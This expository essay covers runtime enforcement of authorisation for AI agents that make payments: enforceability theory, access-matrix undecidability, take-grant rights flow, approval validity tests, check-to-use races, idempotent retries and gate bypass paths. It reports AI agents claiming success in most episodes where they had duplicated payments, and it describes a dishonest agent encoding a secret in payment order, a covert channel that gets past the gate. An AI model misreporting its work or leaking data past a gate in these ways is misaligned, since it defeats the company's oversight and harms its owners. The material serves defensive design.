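Suppose an agent must make each payment and record it in the company's ledger, in either order, before starting the next. An agent that pays first breaks this rule until it records the payment. A gate that can only stop the run has to refuse the payment, even if the ledger entry was about to follow. An edit automaton can instead hold the payment back and let the agent continue as if it had gone through. It releases both actions once the agent submits the ledger entry, and if the agent never does, the payment is never made. Databases similarly keep a transaction's changes provisional until the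 whole transaction is complete.

Ligatti and colleagues require an enforcement mechanism to be sound and transparent. It is sound if the run that comes out always complies, and transparent if it preserves a run that already complied. The strictest version of transparency requires such a run to come out unchanged.

Under this strict version, edit automata can enforce almost any policy that Ligatti and colleagues call an infinite renewal property, meaning that an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings comply. The empty run must also comply, and an algorithm must be able to check whether a finite run complies. The ledger rule qualifies because the agent must complete each pair of payment and entry before it starts the next. A run that follows the rule complies again after every pair, while a run that leaves a pair incomplete never complies again. All safety properties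 also qualify, so edit automata can enforce strictly more than gates that only stop runs.

They still can't enforce "every signed payment is eventually made" in general. Consider an office where the next signature always arrives before the previous payment goes out:

Sign(1), Sign(2), Pay(1), Sign(3), Pay(2), Sign(4), Pay(3), ...

Every payment in this run is eventually made, so the run complies. But from the first signature on, at least one invoice is always waiting, so the only beginning of the run that complies is the empty one. Ligatti and colleagues find this pattern in programs that open and close resources. An edit automaton can ensure that every open resource is eventually closed if there is one resource, but not if there are more. The payment gate could insert each payment immediately after its signature, but this would change the order of a run that already complied. A company might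 accept the new order, though the bank could still reject a payment.

In practice, a monitor also can't hold an action back if it needs the action's result before deciding. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Likewise, the gate can't hold a payment back until its ledger entry arrives if the entry has to contain the bank's reference number. A monitor also can't insert actions that require a secret key it lacks, and the officer's signature should be one of these.

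### Events that a gate can only observe

"The bank must receive every signed payment within three days" is a safety property, since a violation occurs at a definite moment. No gate can enforce it by refusing actions, because the violation happens when the third day ends, and a gate can't stop time from passing. Schneider had noticed this problem, so his theorem states only a necessary condition. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned it into a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

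They divide events into controllable ones, which the gate can prevent, and those it can only observe. Ticks of the clock are only observable. Consider a system whose possible finite runs an algorithm can recognise. A policy for that system is enforceable if and only if:

1. Every possible run that breaks the policy has a beginning that no continuation can repair, and this beginning does not end with an event that the gate can only observe.
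2. An algorithm can decide, for any finite beginning, whether it has a continuation that complies.
3. The empty run complies.

The first condition, which is new, requires that the gate always have a last chance to refuse before a violation becomes certain. Two rules from Basin and colleagues illustrate it. One forbids logins for three time units after a failure, and a gate can enforce it by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. The other requires a delivery within three time units of each request. The event that breaks this rule is a clock tick, which the gate cannot refuse, and until that tick the delivery could still have come, so the rule is not enforceable.

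#### An approval that expires on the way to the bank

Suppose the officer's approval is good for three hours. The gate controls one event, Send, which passes the payment command to the bank. It can only observe the officer's signature, the hourly ticks of the clock and the bank's debit. The company could write the expiry rule in two ways:

- *Sending rule*: the gate sends the command only while the approval is at most three hours old.
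- *Debit rule*: the bank debits the account only while the approval is at most three hours old.

Now consider the run

Sign, tick, tick, tick, Send, tick, Debit

The approval is three hours old at Send and four hours old at Debit. This run complies with the sending rule. The gate can enforce that rule because any run that breaks it does so at a Send, which the gate can refuse.

The run breaks the debit rule at an event that the gate can't prevent. The gate's last chance to intervene was at Send, but the run could still have satisfied the rule then, because the bank could have debited the account at once or rejected the command. The debit rule therefore fails the first condition, and no gate in this position can enforce it exactly.

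The company can fix this in two ways. It can move the check to the bank, which controls the debit, by putting the expiry time in the command and having the bank refuse late commands. Or it can add a safety margin. If the bank promises to carry out each command within an hour or drop it, the gate can stop sending commands once the approval is more than two hours old. The gate can enforce this stricter rule, which implies the debit rule when combined with the bank's promise. However, the gate will also refuse some payments that would have arrived in time.

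Engineers who automate factories had met the same problem earlier. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory, in which a supervisor watches a machine and can disable some of its events but not others. Let L be the set of finite runs that the machine can produce, K̄ the set of beginnings that the specification allows, and Σᵤ the set of events that the supervisor can't disable. Ramadge and Wonham call the specification controllable if

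K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

In words, an allowed beginning must remain allowed after any uncontrollable event that could come next. The debit rule fails this test because "Sign, tick, tick, tick, Send, tick" is allowed, but the bank can then add a Debit, and the resulting sequence is not allowed. Basin and colleagues mention control theory only as a field with similar classifications of events, but their proof contains an inclusion of the same form.

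Ramadge and Wonham also showed that an uncontrollable specification has a largest controllable part. This is the least restrictive rule a supervisor can enforce without violating the original specification. In the example, it is the two-hour cut-off.

The distinction also affects the basic guarantee that no debit happens without a signature. If the gate sends an unsigned command, the guarantee isn't broken yet, since the bank may reject the command. The gate enforces a different rule, "no Send without a signature". The guarantee about debits follows from that rule only if every debit needs a Send, and an agent with a password for the bank's web portal can cause a debit without a Send.

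A budget has the same weakness if the gate counts debits. The agent can send three commands for 400 euros each before the bank reports the first debit, so the gate's total is still zero at each decision. The gate should count each command at Send, as *Agenra* does when it counts a call against the quota on admission.

Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, put these models into one scheme with four kinds of action.

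| Kind of action | Can the gate block it? | Can the gate insert it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Suppressible | yes | no | an email that the agent wants to send |
| Insertable | no | yes | an extra delay before a request |
| Observable | no | no | a tick of the clock |

In this scheme, Schneider treats all actions as suppressible, Ligatti and colleagues treat them all as controllable, and Basin and colleagues allow a mix of suppressible and observable actions. A company has to sort the events at its gate into these categories before it can tell which results apply.

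#### Checking a rule before building the gate

Basin and colleagues show that a computer can decide whether a written policy is enforceable for some policy languages but not others. For policies given as finite-state automata, an algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so in practice the running time may grow exponentially with the size of the automaton. For temporal logic with time limits, such as "within three hours", the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory needed may grow exponentially with the length of the formula. For pushdown automata, which add a stack and can express rules such as "undo all steps in reverse order", no algorithm can decide every case. If a policy in one of the first two languages is enforceable, Basin and colleagues can also construct the monitor from it automatically.

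### Secrecy is not a property of single runs

Suppose the payment agent can read a confidential file that records whether the company plans to take over a competitor. The agent has two signed payments to make, one to supplier A and one to supplier B, and may make them in either order. A dishonest agent pays A first if the takeover is planned and B first if it isn't. An accomplice at supplier A can then work out the secret from when the money arrives. Both payments have valid signatures, so the gate allows both.

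Four combinations are conceivable:

| Takeover planned? | Paid first | Honest agent | Dishonest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | A | possible | possible |
| yes | B | possible | never happens |
| no | A | possible | never happens |
| no | B | possible | possible |

The order reveals nothing if the honest agent chooses it at random, but it reveals everything with the dishonest agent. Both agents can produce the run in the first row, so testing that run alone cannot show whether it leaked anything. That depends on what would have happened if the file had said "no". Schneider uses this argument to show that information flow fails the first of his three conditions, so no monitor of his kind can exactly enforce the absence of information flow.

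The table also shows that stopping runs can make secrecy worse. A gate that refused the two middle combinations would make the honest agent leak. This can happen by accident, for example if a gate refuses all payments to companies on a secret list of takeover targets. The agent can then find out which companies are on the list by requesting small payments and seeing which are refused.

Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in 1973 as the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on confidential data while preventing it from passing the data on. One of his examples was the bill that the program produces for its services, a legitimate output in which the program can encode data for its owner. Another was the program's use of the machine, which can leak data because other users can notice when the machine slows down.

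An agent can use permitted payments to transmit information. Six approved payments can go out in 720 different orders, so the agent can transmit any number from 1 to 720 by choosing the order of one batch. The gate can remove this choice by releasing payments in order of payment number, but the agent may still have others, such as which day to submit the batch.

In practice, a monitor can prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. Schneider's first example of a security automaton forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. Such a rule also blocks many harmless messages. Under this rule, an accounts-payable agent that read the takeover file could not pay suppliers afterwards, so the company would do better to keep the file away from the agent.

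### When permissions can change

So far, the set of people who may sign has been fixed. In a real company, rights change when, for example, the officer goes on holiday and appoints a deputy, or an agent starts a helper agent and gives it access to the supplier files. A gate can check each change against the rules for changes. Schneider gives a security automaton for this, whose state is the current table of everybody's rights. But the company also wants to know beforehand whether a series of permitted changes could give an agent the right to sign.

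In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this question for all systems. They call it the "safety" question, using the word differently from its use in "safety property".

Their model is a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a user or a program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has to the object. The table changes only through a fixed set of commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a series of simple operations: it can enter or delete a right, and create or destroy a subject or an object. For the payment example, one command might be:

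*Appoint(boss, deputy, account)*: if "own" is in the cell (boss, account), enter "sign" into the cell (deputy, account).

A system is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands enters that right into a cell that didn't contain it before. By this definition, *Appoint* makes the system unsafe for "sign" even if the boss only appoints sensible people. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing trustworthy subjects from the table before asking whether the system is safe. The company would leave out the officer and ask what everyone else could do.

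#### Why no algorithm works for every system

The proof shows that the commands can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned at one cell, and an internal state. At each step, following a fixed list of instructions, it replaces the symbol under the head, moves the head one cell left or right, and changes its state. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s led to the result that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state.

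Harrison and colleagues translate the machine into rights:

- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject has the right "own" to the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that its subject has to itself.
- The machine's state also becomes a right, which only the subject at the position of the head has to itself.

Every instruction of the machine becomes one or two commands. Suppose that when the machine is in state q and reads X, it should write Y, move left and go into state p. The command tests whether a subject s owns a subject s′, and whether s′ has the rights q and X to itself. If so, it deletes q and X, then gives s′ the right Y to itself and s the right p to itself. When the head moves past the end of the used tape, a command creates a new subject, so the tape can grow without limit.

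At most one command applies at any moment, and it carries out the machine's next move. The right that stands for the final state appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always decide whether a right might appear could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither affects the undecidability result. It also proves undecidability for the more specific question that a company would ask, which is whether a particular subject can ever obtain a particular right to a particular object.

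#### What the result leaves possible

The theorem of Harrison and colleagues rules out a single method that works for every set of commands. They noted that it doesn't rule out proofs about individual systems, so a company with ten delegation commands may well be able to prove that none of them ever leads to an agent with signing rights. But one can construct a single set of commands for which no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table.

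Restricting the commands can make the question decidable, but the useful restrictions aren't obvious. The table combines results from Harrison and colleagues with later ones that Bishop summarises in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*.

| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
| None | no |
| Each command performs a single operation | yes |
| No command creates subjects or objects | yes, but it probably takes exponential time |
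| Nothing is ever deleted, and commands test up to two rights | no |
| Nothing is ever deleted, and commands test only one right | yes |
| New subjects never have more rights than their creators, and types of subject can't create each other in a circle | yes |

Single-operation commands are too weak for ordinary use. Such a command can't create a file and make somebody its owner in one step, so Harrison and colleagues call systems limited to such commands unrealistic.

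### The take-grant model

Another approach is to fix the commands and study the resulting system. According to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented such a system in 1976, the same year as the undecidability result. The time needed to answer the question for their system grows only in proportion to its size.

The take-grant model, as Bishop describes it, represents a system as a graph. The points are subjects and objects, and an arrow from one point to another carries the rights that the first has to the second. Four rules change the graph:

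- *Take*: a subject with the right "take" to a point can copy any right that the point has.
- *Grant*: a subject with the right "grant" to a point can give it any right that the subject has.
- *Create*: a subject can create a new point and have any rights to it.
- *Remove*: a subject can give up its own rights to a point.

The consequences are less obvious than the rules. Suppose a planning agent has "take" over a worker agent, so that it can use the worker's access when necessary. The planner can also read a file with the bank password. The worker has no rights over the planner. If the two cooperate, the worker can still get access to the password:

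1. The worker creates a folder, with "take" and "grant" rights to it.
2. The planner takes the "grant" right to the folder from the worker.
3. The planner grants the folder the right to read the password file.
4. The worker takes this right from the folder.

Rights can therefore pass in either direction along an arrow between cooperating subjects, whether the arrow is labelled "take" or "grant". Bishop calls a maximal group of subjects connected by such arrows an island, and every member can obtain any right that another member has.

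This leads to an exact test for whether x can ever obtain a given right to y. If x doesn't already have the right, something else must hold it. A subject must be that holder or be able to take the right from it, and a subject must be x or be able to pass the right to x. A chain of islands must connect these two subjects, with suitable paths, called bridges, between neighbouring islands. A computer can check these conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though the rules allow an unlimited number of new subjects. A second, equally fast test covers theft, where x obtains the right without any of its original holders giving it away.

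Both tests concern only rights. Bishop also gives rules for information that moves without any change in rights. For example, if x can read y's files and y can read z's, y may copy z's data to a place where x can read it. An agent with no right to the payroll file can thus learn its contents from an agent that has the right.

### What this means for agents that delegate

A platform on which agents can start other agents and pass on access has a changing access matrix. If each team can write its own delegation commands, with any tests and any number of new agents, the platform may be as general as the model of Harrison and colleagues. If it is, no tool can correctly determine for every possible configuration whether an agent could end up with signing rights.

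The designers can avoid this by giving up some flexibility. They could require that a helper agent never has more rights than the agent that created it, and that types of agent can't create each other in a circle. An algorithm can then decide the question. Or they could use a small fixed set of rules like take and grant, for which the check is fast enough to repeat after every change. In that case, they should assume that connected agents cooperate and treat each island as a single agent with its members' combined rights. This is because one forged invoice could mislead several connected agents.

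For a few critical rights, the company doesn't need to predict whether a request will ever come. "No agent ever receives the right to sign" is a safety property, and the gate can enforce it by refusing each command that would enter "sign" into an agent's row, as long as it controls every such command. This works even on a platform where nobody could have made that prediction.

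## What makes an authorisation valid when the effect happens

Even if no agent ever receives the right to sign, the gate must still check every signature it receives. The signed message may arrive hours after the officer signed it, through an agent that could have altered or copied it. The gate must determine from this message whether the officer's permission covers the debit about to happen.

### Six tests

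A valid authorisation passes six tests. Each row of the table shows a wrongful payment that gets through when the gate leaves out one test and applies the other five.

| Test | Wrongful payment if the gate leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Is the issuer genuine? | The agent writes an approval in the officer's name, without her key. |
| Did the issuer have the right to issue it? | A warehouse clerk signs the payment with his own, genuine key. |
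| Does it match the final action exactly? | The officer signs 900 euros to the supplier, and the agent sends 900 euros to a fraudster. |
| Do its conditions still hold? | The approval ran out on Friday, and the money leaves on Monday, after the company has sent the goods back. |
| Is it free of any revocation? | The officer discovers at noon that the invoice is a forgery and withdraws her approval. The money leaves at one o'clock. |
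| Is it unused? | The agent submits the same approval twice, and the supplier receives 1,800 euros. |

The last test enforces the injective agreement of the formal guarantee.

*The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026) separates the first two tests, which are easy to confuse, with the sentence "A signature is not authority." The document is an Internet-Draft, a work-in-progress proposal to the body that sets many internet standards. Under its rules, the gate must take the accepted keys and signers from the company's own configuration, never from the request, because the agent could include its own key in the request. The gate must also distinguish between kinds of signature, because one that identifies the sending program can't replace the officer's.

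Expiry, revocation and earlier use also need separate checks. An approval signed this morning is invalid if the company revoked the officer's key last night, and one signed a year ago may have expired even if the officer's key is still valid.

*ZeroGate* tests how many invalid requests get through when a gate omits some of its checks. Its test set contains 1,360 requests that a gate should refuse, and the gate with all its checks let none of them through. Without the comparison between the approved and the final action, 140 got through, and without the checks that the approval was still current, 240 did. A gate that only compared the actions let 1,200 through. The ZeroGate team wrote both the requests and the expected answers, so these figures reflect its choice of scenarios and don't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

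Some published payment protocols don't require all six tests. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a "mandate" is a signed record of what a user has authorised. According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), AP2 provides signatures and expiry times but doesn't require the verifier to use up a mandate after one payment or to tie it to the intended payee at execution. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) adds that a stale receipt can settle a lapsed authorisation. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reports 40 previously undocumented problems in AP2 and three similar protocols, including missing links between the parties' messages, ambiguous parsing and duplicate effects. All three papers criticise the written protocols, and a company can add the missing tests to its own gate.

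### Canonical form

To test for an exact match, the gate compares fingerprints. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same number. But one payment can have several spellings:

```
{"payee": "supplier-17", "amount": 900}
{"amount": 900.00, "payee": "supplier-17"}
```

These lines have different hashes, so a gate that hashed them directly would refuse an honest payment whenever some program along the way reordered the fields. The solution is a canonical form, a set of rules that gives each action exactly one spelling. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, use one in EBL-Core, a specification for turning an approved action into a permission to execute it. They define the identity of an action x as

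id(x) = Commit(Canon(x))

where Canon produces the canonical spelling and Commit is, for example, a hash function. Two spellings of the same action must have the same identity, and it must be infeasible to find two different actions that share one.

The opposite problem is more dangerous. Consider this request:

```
{"payee": "supplier-17", "amount": 900, "amount": 9000}
```

Some programs keep the first value of a repeated field and others keep the last. Suppose a payment request gives the amount as 900 euros and then as 9,000. If the checker keeps the first value and the payment program keeps the last, the checker approves 900 euros and the bank pays 9,000. Comparing hashes of the original text doesn't help, because the text never changed. The gate should therefore reject repeated fields. It should also pass on the action it has parsed, in canonical form, so that the payment program doesn't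 have to interpret the original request.

The canonical form also has to contain everything that affects the payment. EBL-Core requires a concrete value for every such field before anyone decides on the action. If the officer signs "900 euros to the supplier's usual account" and the payment program looks up the account number later, anyone who can edit the supplier directory can redirect the money without changing the approval. Schrock warns about exchange rates and default settings for the same reason.

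An agent could also send a different payment with the approved payment's fingerprint. Schrock therefore requires the gate to construct the action from facts it controls and then freeze it. In *ZeroGate*, a trusted program recomputes the fingerprint from the bytes about to be sent. The team tested this with 4,800 file uploads to Microsoft's Azure cloud, then downloaded every file separately and found that all matched the approved contents.

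Under exact matching, even a harmless change needs a new approval. In *ZeroGate*'s example, a pass for a refund of 40 units can't authorise a refund of 30. If the supplier grants a ten-euro discount after the officer has signed, she has to sign again. *ZeroGate*'s fingerprint also includes the software environment that makes the request, so the same payment would need different passes through a browser and through a programming interface.

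### The interval between check and use

Once the gate has frozen the action, the match can't change. But the officer's right to sign, the conditions, the revocations and the record of used approvals lie outside the message, and any of them may change after the gate has checked. Suppose the company allows a payment only if the account covers it:

1. The balance is 1,000 euros. The gate checks that it covers 900 euros, and it does.
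2. A card payment of 300 euros leaves the account.
3. The bank carries out the transfer, and the account is 200 euros overdrawn.

Programmers know this as a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, describes it as a sequence of states:

s —decide→ s′ —other events→ s\* —execute→ new state

The gate decides in state s, but the payment takes place in state s\*. Fernandez proves that no system with separate steps for decision and execution can guarantee that every action is permissible when it happens. The proof assumes that outside events can make an approved action impermissible, and that the gate can't prevent, delay or foresee them. Given these assumptions, the theorem is almost immediate, since a run like the one above is a counterexample to such a guarantee. The theorem is still useful because it shows that better rules wouldn't solve the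 problem, since the gate in the example applied the right rule to the right balance, but too early.

Fernandez also considers a gate that can pass a request to a supervisor. The account may change before the supervisor agrees, so the gate has to check the account's current state again when it acts on the answer.

Checking again at the point of effect can shorten the interval from hours to milliseconds, but a revocation can still arrive between the second check and the debit. The interval closes completely only if the check and the effect form one indivisible step. A database can do this with a transaction that no other operation can interrupt, or with a conditional command, such as "debit 900 euros if the account is still at version 42", which fails if the version has changed since the check.

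Both methods work only if the check and the effect happen in the same system. The bank can check a balance and debit it in one transaction, and the gate can check for revocation and mark an approval as used in one transaction. But the gate can't include the bank's ledger in its transaction, so the company has to move the check to the bank or allow a safety margin, as with the approval that expired on its way to the bank.

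The interval can also occur inside the gate. An early version of *ZeroGate* read the clock and then waited for its turn to write to the database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still be accepted. The team moved the clock reading to after the wait and repeated its cloud and failure experiments.

Companies may still want to approve actions early because it makes the last step faster. With 32 requests in progress at once, preparing passes in advance cut the 95th-percentile time for *ZeroGate*'s final step from 334 to about 10 milliseconds. But the average time from preparation to a verified upload rose from about 0.5 to 2 seconds, which left more time for the facts behind an approval to change.

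Agents add further delay between a check and the action that relies on it, because the model has to process the result of one tool call before making the next. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes rewriting the agent's prompt, monitoring for risky pairs of calls, and merging the checking and acting tools into one. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that on a benchmark of 66 tasks the three measures together reduced the share of executed runs vulnerable to changes between check and action from 12% to 8%. Merging the tools removes the model's processing time, but another program can still intervene between the check and the action unless the receiving system carries out both in one transaction.

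*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines a shorter interval, between when a browser agent chooses a target on a web page and when it clicks. If the page changes in between, the click can have a different effect. For example, an agent that meant to reject a payment on a bank's web portal might approve it.

### The life of a grant in EBL-Core

EBL-Core, from September 2026, brings the tests together in one procedure. Its authors work for Havenlon, the security vendor whose staff also wrote *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*. For the 900-euro transfer, the procedure would have four stages:

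1. *Adjudication*: a program receives the exact payment, a structured record of what the company wanted, two sets of rules, the evidence, the context and the time. It returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason and a derivation that another program can check. It allows the payment only if it fits the company's record, both sets of rules permit it and every required piece of evidence has the status "valid". Evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or contradictory leads to a refusal.
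2. *Release contract*: a record ties this decision to the payment's identity, the versions of the rules, the evidence and a period of validity. Nobody can pay with the contract alone, so the company can safely give a copy to an auditor.
3. *Grant*: if a verified contract says "allow", an issuer creates a grant for this one payment, in the state "issued".
4. *Redemption*: just before the payment, the gate verifies the contract and checks all conditions again. If they hold, the grant becomes "consumed" and the payment happens, in one indivisible step.

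An issued grant can end in three ways:

```
            redeem
          ----------> consumed
            expire
 issued   ----------> expired
            revoke
          ----------> revoked
```

A grant that reaches any of the three end states never becomes usable again. If the officer revokes a grant at the moment the agent redeems it, a single record of the grant's state determines which came first. The gate refuses the payment if the revocation came first; otherwise, the revocation has no effect.

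The context has to be identical at redemption. In the paper's worked example, a transfer of 7,500 units of a digital currency, the context includes the account's balance and the version number of its ledger. Any other payment from the account would therefore invalidate the grant and send the request back to adjudication. A company with 50,000 invoices a year makes about 200 payments each working day, so it would have to choose carefully what to include in the context.

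Wu and colleagues built a small version in Python and tested it:

- 34 static vectors, which are fixed inputs with expected answers, all gave the expected result.
- 15 lifecycle and mutation checks, such as a changed action or a second redemption, also came out as specified.
- In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to redeem the same grant at the same time. Exactly one succeeded, and it produced exactly one test effect.
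- In 100 races between revocation and redemption, the grant always ended in one valid terminal state, and no effect followed a revocation.

These results show that a program can follow the rules consistently, but they don't show that it could do so with a real bank, because the grants were in one program's memory and a single lock covered both the grant's state and the test effect. The program that made the decisions and the one that verified them also came from the same team and shared the code for the canonical form. Wu and colleagues say they don't claim production readiness or deployment-level security. They also say that EBL-Core can't establish that the evidence is true, that the company's record reflects what a person wanted, or that the payment program does what the grant says.

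### Crashes and lost replies

Suppose the gate sends the transfer to the bank and the connection drops before a reply arrives. Either the request was lost and the bank paid nothing, or the bank paid and its reply was lost. Sending the request again could therefore cause a second payment, while not sending it could mean the payment is never made.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking the account and retrying only if the debit is missing can fail when the first request may still be on its way. Until a request waiting in a queue causes its debit, the account looks the same as if the request had been lost. A procedure that reliably gets the invoice paid must eventually send a second request if the first was lost. If the queue is slow enough, the procedure will also send one when the first is only delayed, and the bank will pay twice. Waiting before the retry solves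 this only if there is a known limit on how long a request can take to cause a debit.

Li, who works at Microsoft, tested nine AI models on simulated services in 25,930 episodes. When told to carry out each action exactly once, the strongest models caused duplicates in 0.5% of cases where only the reply was lost, because they checked before retrying. They caused duplicates in 56% of cases where the request was still on its way and in 74% where the network delivered a request twice. The agents also reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect, so a company can't rely on their reports to find double payments.

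The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a one-time identifier that the sender attaches to the request. The receiver acts on each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the sender can safely retry with the same key until it gets an answer. When every operation in Li's simulation accepted such keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the retry, which is a good reason to have the gate, rather than the agent, attach the key.

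*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the identifier as a hash of the agent, the type of action, its details and a time window. For payments, a retry in the next time window gets a new identifier, so the bank could pay twice. Two genuine orders for 900 euros in the same window could also get the same identifier, so the bank would pay only one. A payment number that the company assigns once, before the first attempt, avoids both problems.

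*ZeroGate* puts a one-time identifier into each signed pass. In one database transaction, the gate marks the identifier as used, updates any spending limit and writes a receipt. The request goes out only after that. When eight processes presented the same pass at once, one got through. When eight processes with different passes competed for a limit of three units, three got through. The protection applies only within a single database, so two regional gates with separate databases could each accept a copy of the same pass. Restoring an old backup would also make used passes valid again.

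Because the gate uses up the pass before it sends the request, a crash leaves one of four situations:

| The gate's computer crashes ... | Is the pass used up? | Has the bank paid? |
|---|---|---|
| before the transaction is complete | no | no |
| after the transaction, before sending | yes | no |
| after sending, before the bank acts | yes | not yet |
| after the bank acts, before its reply arrives | yes | yes |

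If the gate saved nothing else, its records look the same in the last three situations. *ZeroGate* produced the second one by killing the process at the right moment. The gate then refused the pass as already used, although nothing had gone out. The test program recovered by resending the saved original request within the pass's five-minute validity. This was safe because the storage service created the file only if none with that name existed, and then compared the contents. For a payment to be safe to resend, the bank would have to refuse a second transfer with the same payment number.

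Schrock is stricter than Li about retries. Before sending a payment request, the gate must record the payment as pending. After a crash, it must treat every pending payment as "indeterminate", because a timeout doesn't prove that the payment failed. It may not send the request again until the bank or another authenticated source has confirmed what happened to that exact payment. If the payment did fail, a new attempt counts as a new action and must satisfy the company's rules again.

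Which rule is better depends on the bank. If the bank reliably recognises repeated identifiers, Li's retries are safe and the supplier gets the money sooner. But the bank may keep identifiers only for a limited time, and would then treat a late retry as a new payment. If the company doesn't know how long the bank keeps them, it should follow Schrock's rule and accept that some suppliers have to wait.

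### Tokens and capabilities

The officer's permission usually reaches the gate through the agent, and its form determines what a thief could do with a copy.

The simplest form of authorisation is a bearer token, a signed message that anyone who holds it can use, like a cinema ticket. An agent could leak one by writing it to a log file or by following an instruction in a forged invoice. The damage a thief could do depends on what the token covers. A token for "any payment" would let them empty the account, but a token for 900 euros to a specific supplier under a specific payment number would only let them pay that supplier's invoice.

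A token can also be tied to a holder by including a public key in it. Whoever presents the token must then prove possession of the matching private key, for example by signing each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Naming the holder in the token without requiring this proof isn't enough. *ZeroGate*'s passes name a holder, but the gate only compares the name with what a trusted program reports, and doesn't require proof with a key. This proof doesn't protect against misuse by the holder. An agent deceived by a forged invoice still has its key, so the gate must also compare the payment with the approval.

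An object capability is a reference that lets a program use an object inside a computer system, and no program can make up such a reference. A program can have one from the start, get one by creating the object, or receive one from a program that already has it. Instead of giving the agent access to the bank connection, the company could give it a reference to an object with a single operation, "pay invoice 4711", that works once. The agent then cannot request a payment to anyone else. To make this permission revocable, the company can give the officer a switch and have the object pass the request to the bank connection only while the switch is on.

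This protection depends on the programming language or operating system to stop programs from forging or bypassing references, and several common languages don't. The reference also has no meaning outside the system. To reach the bank, the payment has to become an ordinary message again, which someone could copy or replay, so the bank still needs to check a signature and a payment number.

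## Whether every path to the effect passes the gate

The six tests of an authorisation all take place at the gate, so they can't stop a payment that leaves the company by another path. The guarantee also requires every path from the agent to the debit to pass the gate or be blocked. This is path coverage, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. The agent's list of tools is a poor guide to these paths, because an agent can often cause a payment through things that nobody thinks of as payment tools.

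### Coverage in a graph

To check coverage, the company can draw a graph. Each point is something that can act or hold data, such as a program, a folder, a person or a bank account. An arrow from one point to another means that the first can make the second act or change what it does. Coverage means that once the gate and its arrows are removed, no route along the remaining arrows leads from the agent to the effect.

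Suppose the company draws this graph:

```
agent -> payment program -> GATE -> bank connection -> debit
agent -> invoice folder -> nightly batch -> bank connection
agent -> web browser
bank portal -> debit
```

The company has deleted the old email with the portal password, so no arrow leads from the agent's web browser to the bank portal. To test coverage, it removes the gate and marks everything the agent can still reach:

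1. From the agent, arrows lead to the payment program, the invoice folder and the web browser.
2. The payment program leads nowhere now, because its only arrow went to the gate. The web browser leads nowhere either. The invoice folder leads to the nightly batch.
3. The nightly batch leads to the bank connection.
4. The bank connection leads to the debit.

The test fails because the agent can save a file in the invoice folder, and the nightly batch pays whatever is there. Whoever set up the batch years ago may have assumed that only trusted employees could write to the folder.

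The company can close this route by removing the agent's permission to write to the folder, but that works only until some other program starts copying the agent's files there. It can instead make the nightly batch send its payments through the gate, which also covers every other way of getting a file into the folder. In general, a control placed closer to the effect closes more routes than one placed closer to the agent.

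A computer can run this test in time proportional to the size of the graph, so the hard part is drawing the graph correctly. When in doubt, the company should draw the arrow, because a missing arrow leads to a false guarantee, while an extra one leads to a false alarm that takes someone an afternoon to rule out. The graph should include routes through people too. If a treasury clerk pays any invoice that the agent emails to her, there is a route from the agent through the clerk to the debit.

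A graph with no workable route to the effect would also pass the test. Wu and colleagues exclude this case by calling a gate non-bypassable only if at least one workable route exists and every such route goes through the gate.

### Missing permission checks in Linux

Linux developers have the same problem on a larger scale, though with the advantage that the whole graph is in the source code. The kernel, the core of the operating system, should check that the requesting program has permission before it performs a sensitive operation. Some of these checks belong to the Linux Security Modules framework, which places "hooks" throughout the kernel where an additional security policy can refuse an operation.

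Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) explain in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* that checks inside the kernel are more secure and faster than intercepting every request at the kernel's edge, but it is harder to verify that they are all in the right places. They built tools that look for missing checks while the kernel runs, but such tools can only examine routes that the test programs use.

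Static analysis avoids that limit by examining source code without running it. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, adapted a tool that works like a programming language's type checker. A type checker can reject a program that uses text where a number is needed, and the adapted tool can similarly report code that uses an unchecked object where the operation needs a checked one.

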